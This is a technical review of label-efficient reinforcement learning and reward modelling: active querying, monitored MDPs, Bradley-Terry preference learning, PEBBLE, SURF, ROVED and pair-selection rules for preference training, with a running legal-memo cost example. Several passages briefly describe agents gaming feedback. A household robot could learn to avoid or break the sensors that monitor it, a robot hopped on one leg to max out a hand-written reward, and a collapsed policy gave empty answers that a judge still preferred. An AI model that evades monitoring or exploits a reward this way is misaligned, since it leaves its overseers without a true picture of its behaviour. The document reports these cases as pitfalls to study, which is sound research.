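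| Task | Best possible set | Guided | Visitation | On-policy visitation | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Tree | 17.8 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 10.3 |
| CliffWalk | −84 | −370 | −463 | −93 | −1,275 |
| FrozenLake | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| TwoRooms | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

No sampling rule was best in every environment. Uniform sampling was the worst on Graph, Tree and CliffWalk but clearly the best on FrozenLake and TwoRooms, where a few rarely visited states matter most. On CliffWalk, choosing what to label by following the current policy worked far better than following the recordings, because a policy trained without the penalties will walk off the cliff, so the next labels go to the places where it falls.

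On larger problems, guided sampling often worked well once the budget was big enough for its value estimates to be useful. In a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway, it scored 54.0 with labels on 30% of states and 58.0 with 45%, then levelled off at 58.3.

All these rules fell far short of the best possible choice when labels were scarce. With only 10% of states labelled, the best set scored 17.1 on Tree, while guided sampling scored 8.0. Adding one state at a time, always the one that most improved the trained policy, matched exhaustive search on the small tasks. But this method requires the true performance of every policy it tries. Picking five of Graph's 16 states this way means training and evaluating 16 + 15 + 14 + 13 + 12 = 70 policies. A developer who could run 70 reliable evaluations of whole policies would have little reason to use only five labels.

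The best sets still show which labels matter. They included states along the optimal path and, where moves sometimes went wrong, nearby states from which the agent could return to it. They covered traps and other penalty states early, so the policy would learn to avoid them. A developer who doesn't know the optimal path can approximate it with expert demonstrations or knowledge of the field.

Chaudhari and colleagues cite an earlier result that helps explain why the optimal path matters. If V*(s) is the best achievable total reward from state s, and R(s′) is the reward in state s′, then ∂V*(s)/∂R(s′) equals the expected number of visits to s′ under the optimal policy, with later visits counting for less. A small change in reward therefore affects the total most in the states that this policy visits often. The value of a label, however, depends on whether it changes the agent's choice, so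 labels on the optimal path are useful where the agent might otherwise leave it. In the long-Y, the whole corridor lies on the optimal path, but none of it is worth scoring because labels there would not change the agent's choice.

The results also depend on treating missing rewards as zero. On TwoRooms every reward except the one at the goal is zero, so one well-placed label is enough for a perfect score. On CliffWalk the agent loses a point at each step, but unlabelled steps appear to carry no penalty. Even the best set of labelled states scored only −66 when it covered 70% of states, compared with −13 at 90%. The CliffWalk results therefore don't support Chaudhari and colleagues' conclusion that good selection gives near-optimal policies with far fewer labels.

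### Paying when learning stalls

VOI calculations need a model of how the environment works. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) uses a simpler signal in robotics. Its method, SPARQ, tracks a measure of progress, such as the robot's distance from its goal. While budget remains, SPARQ requests help when performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for P steps. It must then wait for a cooldown period before requesting help again.

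They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube from a random position on a table. A program simulated the human helper. When the robot requested help, it carried out the helper's action instead of its own, so each query gave the robot a correction as well as feedback.

| Query rule | Success rate | Share of budget used | Return after query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
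| Every step | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ matched constant help with half the queries, but random querying did so too, with slightly fewer queries and a higher return than SPARQ. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest that the task was too simple for the timing of help to matter much, since the robot needed to know only the cube's position. They argue that SPARQ's advantage is that it requests help at a steadier rate, which would be easier on a human helper, and that it should do better on harder tasks. They tested only one simulated task, so their results don't show whether it would.

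The rule also can't distinguish an agent that is stuck from one that has nothing left to learn. Once the success rate reaches 100%, progress stops, so SPARQ can keep requesting help. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H recommend turning queries off when the success rate stays above a threshold. A harder problem for developers with expensive scores is that SPARQ relies on a free measure of progress. In the simulator, that measure is the distance to the cube, reported at every step. If only an expert can tell whether legal memos are getting better, detecting a stall uses up scores too.

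### Scores the agent cannot always buy

An agent may be unable to see its reward because an expert is asleep or a sensor covers only part of a building. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) develops a framework for such cases. The monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward, has its own states and actions, so the agent may have to take several actions, or wait until somebody comes home, before it can see a reward. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent can always see the reward by paying.

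One example is a household robot whose owner is out. If it spills water, nobody penalises it, but the spill is as bad as if the owner were watching. The robot should not treat a lack of feedback as approval, or learn to avoid negative feedback by staying away from sensors or breaking them. It therefore has to estimate the rewards it does not see. In experiments on this problem, ignoring missing rewards or replacing them with zeros can lead to poor policies.

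The exploration problem is similar to the one in the bandit case. *Beyond Optimism* tests agents on small grids with a large coin worth 1, small coins worth 0.1, and monitors that in most versions deduct 0.2 from the agent's total for revealing a reward. Seeing the large coin's value once incurs that 0.2 penalty but can gain the agent 0.9 in every later episode. An optimistic agent, which assumes that anything untested is excellent, still fails to learn this. It takes the nearest coin without using the monitor, sees nothing that would correct its high estimate, and takes the same coin again.

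The remedy is to separate exploration from the reward estimates. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, including the monitor's states, and regularly seeks out the least-tried combination. It explores less often as the counts grow. Of the six methods tested, with 100 runs per task, only this one found the best policy in the vast majority of runs across all the grids and monitors. However, it tries every action in every state, including the unavoidable states that Krueger and colleagues would leave unscored.

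Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* describes a choice between three doors. One leads to a snake and another to gold. The third leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The paper's algorithm makes enough attempts to observe each reward, then assumes the worst about any it still hasn't seen. Here it takes the gold, which avoids the snake but gives up the treasure if there was one. The algorithm learned faster than the count-based method on more than four dozen test problems, and faster still when it knew in advance how the monitor worked.

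### Beyond small tables

Except for Chaudhari and colleagues' Atari-style games and the robot arm, all these experiments used problems small enough to list every state in a table, which makes it possible to count visits and query the same state ten times. A language model almost never writes the same memo twice, so N(s,a) would be zero or one for nearly every answer. In a plain table, a score for one state also gives no information about any other. An expert's verdict on one memo should help predict the verdicts on similar memos, which could make each score more valuable than it is in the tabular calculations. Choosing pairs of language-model answers for people to compare depends heavily on such similarities.

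In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) trained a simulated robot to water plants. The robot earns a point for watering a dry plant and loses one for watering a wet plant, but it sees these rewards only in some situations. A neural network learned from the rewards the robot saw to predict the ones it didn't. In some environments the robot came close to the best policy even though it could never observe certain rewards, which would be impossible with a table that stores a separate reward estimate for each situation.

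The network could also wrongly apply what it had learned to new cases, as a robot would if it learned to water ferns and then watered a cactus the same way. To guard against this, Mohammedalamen and Bowling train several reward predictors, sample N of them at each update, and improve the policy on the average of the k that give it the lowest value. With N = 10 and k = 2, the policy has to do reasonably well according to the two most pessimistic of the ten sampled predictors. The robot therefore learns to be cautious where the predictors disagree, and its behavior changes little where they agree.

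## Learning to predict scores from a small sample

An expert who compares 1,000 pairs of legal memos reveals a good deal about how she would judge other memos. If she nearly always prefers the memo that addresses the strongest counter-argument, she will probably do so again. A reward model learns such patterns from her choices and can then score tens of thousands of memos she will never read. The policy can train on those scores.

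### From comparisons to scores

The policy writes a batch of memos. The expert compares some of them in pairs and picks the better memo in each pair. The developer fits the reward model to the expert's choices, uses it to score every memo, and updates the policy to raise those scores. The cycle then repeats with new memos from the updated policy.

The fitting step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Each memo has a score r̂, and the gap between two scores determines how likely the expert is to prefer one memo to the other:

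P(A ≻ B) = exp r̂(A) / (exp r̂(A) + exp r̂(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r̂(A) − r̂(B)))),

where A ≻ B means that she prefers A. Chess ratings work in the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. If a rollout has many steps, r̂ is the sum of the predicted rewards for the steps.

Training chooses the scores that make the expert's actual choices most probable, by minimising

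loss = −Σ [ μ log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − μ) log P(B ≻ A) ],

where the sum runs over all the comparisons, and μ is 1 if she chose A, 0 if she chose B and ½ if she called it a tie.

Suppose the reward model scores memo A at 1.2 and memo B at 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives A a 69% chance of being the expert's choice. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 if she picks A and −log 0.31 = 1.17 if she picks B. If she picks B, the slope of the loss with respect to each score has magnitude 0.69, the probability the model gave A. With a step size of 0.5, A's score falls by 0.345 and B's rises by the same amount. The gap shrinks to 0.11, and A's predicted chance drops to 53%. In a real reward model, the step changes the weights of a network, so the scores of similar memos change too.

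Adding 5 to every score changes none of the formula's probabilities, so a reward model has no natural zero. The formula also requires all the memos to fit on one scale, which is impossible if the expert prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When the gap between two scores is large, the formula gives mistakes very little probability. With a gap of 7, the worse memo has about one chance in a thousand of being chosen, so a single careless click adds a loss of about 7 and can distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. The worse memo then always has at least a 5% chance of being chosen, so no single click can add a loss of more than 3.

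### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the whole cycle on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm watched pairs of clips, with instructions to "select the one in which better things happen". They averaged three to five seconds per comparison, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. To remove other clues to the goal, the team blacked out the score on the Atari screen and let a robot's episode continue after the robot fell over, because an agent could learn from an early ending that falling is bad.

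On the robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training with the true reward. Training with 1,400 comparisons made by a program using the true reward worked slightly better than training with that reward directly. One possible reason is that the reward predictor gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later, which makes learning easier. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human comparisons gave better results than the program's because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

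Atari was harder, and the contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each game. With 3,300 comparisons from the program, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert they neared that level but learned more slowly, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout they improved a great deal without reaching it. The 5,500 human comparisons often worked about as well as the program's 3,300. On Qbert, the agent trained by people never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But on the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent they trained beat one trained on the true score with a similar algorithm.

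The team also taught behaviours that nobody had written a reward for. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and the Enduro agent learned to drive alongside other cars from about 1,300.

Christiano and colleagues estimate that a learned reward cuts the number of interactions that need feedback by a factor of roughly 1,000. For their Atari agents, counting comparisons gives a larger reduction than this, and counting the steps people watched gives a smaller one. The agents trained for 50 million steps with 5,500 comparisons, or about one for every 9,000 steps. Each comparison showed the judge two clips of 25 steps, so people watched about 275,000 steps, or one in 180.

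The evidence is limited because each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, while the curves for the program's feedback average three or five runs, and because a member of the team judged two of the robot tasks. The judgements were also unusually cheap. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of labour, worth $36 at the American minimum wage, and that a day of computing cost $25. At the lawyer's rate of $50 per comparison, they would cost $250,000.

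The team also removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. Choosing pairs at random sometimes worked better than choosing those on which the predictors disagreed, and collecting all the comparisons at the start led to the endless Pong rallies.

The remaining tests were about what to ask the judge. On the robot tasks, training on comparisons worked much better than training on the true total reward of each clip, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari neither was consistently better. Comparing single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons. The reward predictor learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. The team therefore used the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length. By the same reasoning,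 a lawyer who needs ten minutes to learn the facts of a case should judge more than one paragraph about it.

### Exploring before the first judgement

A robot with an untrained policy twitches at random, and a person comparing two clips of twitching can't say much of use. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, start with a period of exploration that needs no judge. For its first 10,000 steps the robot earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states,

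r(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖,

where s_k is the k-th nearest to s among the states it has already visited. The robot learns to move in varied and fairly coherent ways, so the first comparisons show the judge real differences.

PEBBLE also makes better use of old rollouts than the algorithms in the 2017 experiments, which learned only from fresh experience. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the reward for all of the robot's stored experience, which takes very little computation, and trains on it again.

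On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward after a program had made 1,400 comparisons. Lee and colleagues also ran the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm, but even with as many as 2,100 comparisons it did worse than the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Robot-arm tasks needed more comparisons, with limits of 2,500 to 10,000 for four tasks, such as opening a window, and up to 50,000 for two harder ones.

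Lee and colleagues acted as the judges themselves and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. The 2017 backflip took 900, but neither team measured how good its backflips were, so the two backflip figures are only roughly comparable. Lee and colleagues used another 200 comparisons to correct a two-legged robot that had learned to hop along on one leg, which earned the maximum score under the benchmark's hand-written reward.

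This kind of exploration can go wrong when novelty is unrelated to the task. The formula measures distance between states, so a robot with a camera could earn reward indefinitely by watching a flickering screen. A real robot may also break something while it looks for unfamiliar states. Lee and colleagues added exploration to the 2017 method and saw improvement on two of the three walking and running tasks. This step adds little for a language model, because it can already write varied, coherent memos before any expert reads them.

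### Labels that the model supplies itself

After a few hundred comparisons, the reward model can predict the expert's choice in some other pairs almost with certainty. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, treat these predictions as if they were the expert's own answers. They take pairs that nobody has judged, keep those for which the predicted probability exceeds a threshold τ, and add them to the training data:

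loss = loss on expert labels + λ × loss on pseudo-labels with P > τ.

A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, and λ sets its weight. Park and colleagues set λ to 1 and the threshold τ to 0.99 or 0.999. In the Bradley-Terry formula, these thresholds correspond to score gaps of 4.6 and 6.9, so a pseudo-label is used only when the model scores one item in the pair much higher than the other.

They also use cropping to get more training examples from each expert label. They cut random stretches of 45 to 55 steps from two 60-step clips, assuming the expert would still prefer the same clip. Cropping also makes the pseudo-labels more useful. If the model already gives an answer a 99% chance, training on that answer moves the scores by at most a fiftieth as much as it would for an undecided pair. The model may be less sure about the cropped version, in which case training on it helps the model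 learn to judge both versions alike.

SURF adds these two steps to PEBBLE. On the window-opening task, it matched training on the true reward after 400 comparisons, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. It matched training on the true reward on four of six robot-arm tasks, and on a walking task its advantage over PEBBLE was greatest with only 50 or 100 comparisons. The sixfold reduction in comparisons on the window task may not be typical, since another team later found that SURF improved on PEBBLE only moderately across eight robot-arm tasks.

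Pseudo-labels harm training when the model is confident and wrong. Suppose the longer memo happened to be better in nearly all of the first 100 comparisons. The model will be most confident about pairs with very different lengths, and the pseudo-labels will increase that confidence. A high threshold doesn't remove this error, because the error itself makes the model confident. Park and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.95 was too low and that using too many unjudged pairs slightly reduced performance. However, a program with access to the true reward made every comparison in their tests, so the initial labels contained no mistakes for the pseudo-labels to reinforce.

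Altering the clips has risks too. Adding random noise to the robot's recorded states made results worse than leaving the states unchanged. Cropping fails if the cut removes the moment that decided the comparison, such as the robot dropping the cube. Cropping would be a poor method for legal memos, because removing one paragraph can turn sound advice into bad advice.

Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler version of the same idea, fitting an estimator to the early comparisons and letting it answer some of the later ones. They report that this cuts human input by up to 30% with no significant loss of reward, though here too a program supplied the "human" answers. An estimator that stops learning early is also likely to fail when the policy behaves in new ways.

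They also propose recording how strongly the judge prefers a clip, on a scale from 0 to 1, which in principle gives more information per comparison. But the program bases this number on how good the winning clip is, regardless of how much better it is than the other clip. If both clips are excellent and almost equal, the slightly better one still gets a score close to 1. The higher rewards in their experiments therefore don't show how useful graded answers from people would be.

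### Filling the gaps with zeros

The crudest way to use unscored data is to give it a reward of zero. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using recorded robot data in which 10,000 steps had individual rewards, rather than comparisons, and up to a million had no labels. The method treats zero as the lowest possible reward, so if a task has penalties, its rewards must first be shifted upwards. Otherwise unscored steps look better than scored ones, as happened on CliffWalk.

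Treating missing scores as zeros does no harm if the scored steps are chosen at random. When a random 10% of steps are scored, each action's average reward is a tenth of its true value, and dividing all rewards by ten doesn't change which policy is best. The unscored steps still show the agent where its actions lead. But zeros can make a worse action look better if some actions are scored more often than others. If an action is worth 1 but only 1% of its recordings have scores, its average is 0.01. An action worth 0.2, with scores on half its recordings, averages 0.1 and looks ten times better.

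Yu and colleagues prove a bound in which the error from having too little data grows with the square of the task's length, while the error from false zeros grows only in proportion to the length. Long tasks with few scores therefore benefit most. They also test a version that keeps only the unscored steps whose value is high by a deliberately cautious estimate. The table gives their results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with higher scores better. "Expert", "medium" and "random" describe the policy that produced the data.

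| Scored data | Unscored data | Scored data only | Zeros added | Zeros, promising steps only | True rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
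| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Adding unscored data with rewards of zero made results worse in two of the seven cases, for different reasons. With expert scored data and medium unscored data, the result was only 64.6 even with the true rewards, so the mediocre recordings caused the loss. With medium scored data and random unscored data, the true rewards raised the result to 38.9 but the zeros lowered it to 9.9, so the loss came from the false rewards. Selecting the promising steps prevented the loss in both cases.

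Giving unscored data a reward of zero can even work better than using a learned reward predictor. In a maze that a four-legged robot had to cross, the agent scored 17.2 with the scored data alone, 82.7 when unscored data was added with zero rewards, and 0.0 when it was added with predicted rewards. In a maze like this the reward comes only at the goal, so zero is correct for nearly every step. Predicted rewards can also be too high, which draws the policy to the places where they are overestimated, and a wrong zero avoids this because it is never too high. Across four robot-arm tasks, prediction averaged 41.0% success and zeros 56.4%, but at closing a door prediction succeeded 99.3% of the time and zeros only 12.3%.

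Giving unscored examples a score of zero would help little with legal memos. Unscored robot data is useful largely because it shows what happens after each action, but a memo is a single action with nothing after it. The zeros would only label every memo the expert hasn't read as worthless.

### Starting from a pretrained model

The reward predictors in the 2017 experiments began with random weights, so on Atari they had to learn from comparisons alone what a ball or a paddle looks like, as well as which events are good. Starting from a network that already represents such features greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. To make a reward model for text, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train it with the Bradley-Terry loss. The network can already distinguish a memo that answers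 the question from one that avoids it, so the comparisons mainly have to teach it how much the expert cares about the difference.

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) measured how many labels a pretrained model saves in robotics. The method, ROVED, starts from a model that converts both images and text into lists of numbers, so that the numbers for a picture of an open door are close to those for the words "open the door". An image from a clip of the robot scores higher the closer its numbers are to those for the task description. The model can then compare two clips by adding up the scores in each, without asking anyone for a label.

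These comparisons are too noisy to train on alone, and agents that relied only on such models did not achieve meaningful success. ROVED therefore checks each label against the reward model:

- If the two roughly agree, it keeps the label.
- If the reward model gives the label less than about one chance in a thousand, it reverses the label.
- If the case falls in between, the pair may go to the oracle, which is the paper's name for the source of expert scores.

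Training begins with 250 oracle labels. After that, the method draws 128 new pairs every 3,000 steps and sends at most 32 to the oracle. The oracle's answers also train two small layers added on top of the pretrained model, whose original weights stay fixed. At the same time, these layers learn to identify which action led from one image to the next, which requires no labels.

Ghosh and colleagues ran ROVED on eight robot-arm tasks, five times each. On most of them it matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle labels. The reduction was larger on three harder tasks: 63.5% for pressing a button, 66.6% for sweeping an object into a hole and 80% for opening a drawer. ROVED also did better than SURF on every task when both had the same number of labels.

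The adapted model transferred to related tasks, for example from closing a window to opening one. In the best case, it needed 2,500 labels on the second task to match PEBBLE with 25,000, a reduction of 90%. In the other case, the reduction was at least 75%. These figures exclude the labels for the first task, so the reduction is smaller for a developer who needs only one of the two skills.

The team then tested ROVED with parts removed. When the pretrained model did not learn from the oracle, success rose at first and later fell as the model's labels became less accurate. The same happened when the model was not trained to work out actions from images, because the oracle's early answers described a weak policy and gave little information about the better one that followed. Choosing pairs for the oracle at random still gave reasonable results, sometimes better than PEBBLE's with the same number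 of labels, but worse than the full method's.

A large vision-language model can also serve as the oracle. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle on a few of the tasks, ROVED did as well with 10,000 judgements as an earlier method did with 20,000. Gemini took about five seconds per judgement, while the small pretrained model took less than a hundredth of a second.

The reward model also inherits the pretrained model's mistakes. If the pretrained model scores a gripper resting against a closed door almost as highly as an open door, the reward model starts with the same error, which the oracle's labels have to correct. The rule for reversing labels can make this worse, because a reward model that is confidently wrong will also reverse correct labels. Ghosh and colleagues report no test with human judges, whose errors would add to both problems. Even the best case used 2,500 oracle labels,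 which is practical when a judgement takes a few seconds but would cost $125,000 at the lawyer's $50 each.

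## Choosing which comparisons people should judge

Suppose the policy writes eight memos on each of 1,000 legal questions. The eight memos on each question form 28 pairs, so there are 28,000 possible comparisons, but the budget covers only 1,000. Acquisition rules that use the reward model's predictions to choose among them have had mixed results. They sometimes did worse than random choice in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, but did better than random choice in Ghosh and colleagues' robot tests.

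### What each rule looks for

Let p be the probability under the Bradley-Terry model that the expert prefers the first answer. Her choice is hardest to predict when p is near 50%. The variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. This variance also measures how much information one judgement provides about the gap between the two answers' scores, so it takes nearly three judgements at 90% to provide as much as one at 50%.

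A prediction of 50% can mean two different things, however. The reward model may have good evidence that the memos are equally good, or it may have no evidence about them at all. Suppose a developer trains ten reward models on different samples of the comparisons, and all ten give 50%. The expert's choice then says nothing about which model is right. If five models give 90% and five give 10%, the average is still 50%, but her choice is strong evidence for one group against the other. Information gain distinguishes these cases:

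gain = H(average p) − average H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits when all ten models give 50%, and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits when they split.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for choosing which answers people should compare, using both a predicted score and an uncertainty for each answer. Suppose the reward model predicts 2.0 ± 0.3 for answer A, 1.6 ± 0.5 for B and 0.2 ± 0.9 for C. The plausible range for each comparison runs from the case where the first answer has its lowest score and the second its highest, to the case where the first has its highest and the second its lowest.

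| Pair | Chance that the first wins | p(1 − p) | Plausible range | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 0.24 | 40% to 77% | 37 points |
| A and C | 86% | 0.12 | 65% to 95% | 31 points |
| B and C | 80% | 0.16 | 50% to 94% | 44 points |

The rules choose as follows:

- Picking the most even odds gives A and B.
- InfoMax picks the widest range, which gives B and C.
- Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random score for each answer from its plausible range and takes the highest, then redraws until a different answer comes out on top. C's range never rises above B's, so the pair is A and B.
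- MaxMinLCB takes the answer with the best worst-case chance against any rival, here A, and pairs it with its most dangerous rival, B.
- Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest score from one random draw and the lowest from another. C is always lowest and A is highest in 87% of draws, so the pair is usually A and C.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest plausible chance of a win, which is A over C at 95%.

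InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, in which a learner compares slot machines two at a time. DTS and MaxMinLCB are designed to lose as little as possible while finding the best machine, so they soon stop trying the bad ones. Melikidze and colleagues instead designed DRTS and DeltaUCB around the hypothesis that a model learns more from a large difference in quality between two answers than from the high quality of either.

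### A test with answers from 30 models

Melikidze and colleagues used 30 language models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, to answer about 60,000 prompts. Each selection rule picked one pair of answers per prompt, in batches of 64 prompts. A large language model acted as the judge and scored answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. After each batch, the team updated 20 small networks that predicted scores from the internal features of an existing reward model. They used the average of the 20 predictions as the predicted score and the spread as the uncertainty.

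They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each rule's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and measured its average gain on four benchmarks. They also trained a separate reward model on the same pairs and tested how well it ranked answers. Both gains are on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table includes two other methods. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 answers and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen uses no judge and always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, treating the larger model's answer as the better one.

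| Rule | Mean score of preferred answer | Mean score of rejected answer | Gain of trained model | Gain of reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
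| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |

Training on pairs chosen by DRTS improved the model nearly three times as much as training on random pairs, while all three dueling-bandit rules did worse than random. DTS and MaxMinLCB paired excellent answers with others almost as good, so DPO had little contrast to learn from. InfoMax mostly chose answers from small, older models, because their quality varied so much that it was hard to predict. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than training on 60,000 random pairs.

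About half of DRTS's average gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with another model's. Without that benchmark, DRTS's average gain is 0.083, still more than twice the 0.036 gain from random pairs.

The reward-model results favour selection much less. The table shows single runs, and when Melikidze and colleagues repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the reward models' average gains were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from random pairs. On another, larger set of prompts, random pairs gave a gain of 0.360, slightly better than the 0.348 from DRTS. The team suggests that variety matters more than contrast for a reward model, which has to rank answers of every quality. Only the reward model trained on DeltaQwen's pairs did far worse than the rest, probably because those pairs contained answers from just two models.

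The trained model's five-seed averages were also lower, at 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB. One likely reason is that the team chose the active rules' settings based on results from the same benchmarks. The random method has no such settings, so the comparison somewhat favours the active rules, though a gain of 0.114 is still far above 0.046.

Much of the advantage depends on using DPO. With IPO, another way of training directly on preferences, DRTS gained 0.158 and random pairs gained 0.123. With a third method, SimPO, the gains were 0.181 and 0.166, a difference no larger than the usual variation between runs. When InfoMax was used with IPO, the trained model lost almost all its ability at school mathematics.

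The pairs that worked best with DPO in DeltaQwen needed no judgements, which matters to a developer who pays $50 for each one. When one answer is obviously better, the expert's verdict mostly confirms the prediction. The developer could accept the predicted winner in pairs with a large gap and save the expert for pairs where her verdict is hard to predict. The risk is that the predictions are systematically wrong. For example, a fluent memo that cites a repealed statute may score well above a clumsy but correct one, and only the expert would notice.

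### Random pairs from the model in training

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested selection in online training, where the current policy writes the answers. They used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and tasks that tested harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. Their active method picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable. Among those prompts, it picks the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward,

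r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ],

which measures how much more probable training has made the answer. The judges were DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model; Skywork, a stronger one; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.

Oh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the active method. Random selection had the higher average win rate against the starting model in 17 of their 27 combinations of task, judge and model. It was also ahead in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows six of the 27, each averaged over three runs. It also includes the change in accuracy on standard benchmarks, to check whether the model kept its general abilities.

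| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Change in accuracy, random | Change in accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
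| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

The active method's clearest benefit was in training Gemma-2B to be harmless. With the Beaver or DeBERTa judge, some runs that used random selection collapsed and lost most of their general ability, but none of the active runs did. In one collapsed run, the model ended up giving only empty answers, which Beaver still scored above the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time.

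Oh and colleagues therefore suggest that active selection may make fragile training more stable, but this benefit is not reliable either. On instruction following with DeBERTa, at least one Llama-3.2-3B run collapsed with active selection, while none did with random selection. On the same task with Skywork, some Gemma-2B runs collapsed under each method.

Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active method, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. Assuming a graphics processor costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents. That hardly matters when an expert charges $50 per judgement, but it is a serious drawback when an AI judge supplies labels for a fraction of a cent each.

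### Why the two studies disagree

Oh and colleagues' method also selects for large gaps once it has chosen the prompts, so the difference between seeking uncertainty and seeking large gaps can't explain the conflict.

The pool of candidate answers is the most likely cause. Melikidze and colleagues repeated their DRTS test with fewer models in the pool:

| Models in the pool | Gain of trained model with DRTS |
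|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.112 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 0.090 |
| 15 smallest | 0.073 |
| 15 largest | 0.017 |

When all the answers came from large models, even DRTS could not find pairs with enough contrast, and most of its benefit disappeared. Answers from a single policy probably differ even less in quality. They cover the mistakes the policy is making now, but they do so even when paired at random. Melikidze and colleagues did not test random pairs in the smaller pools, so it is unclear how much of DRTS's lead over them would have remained there.

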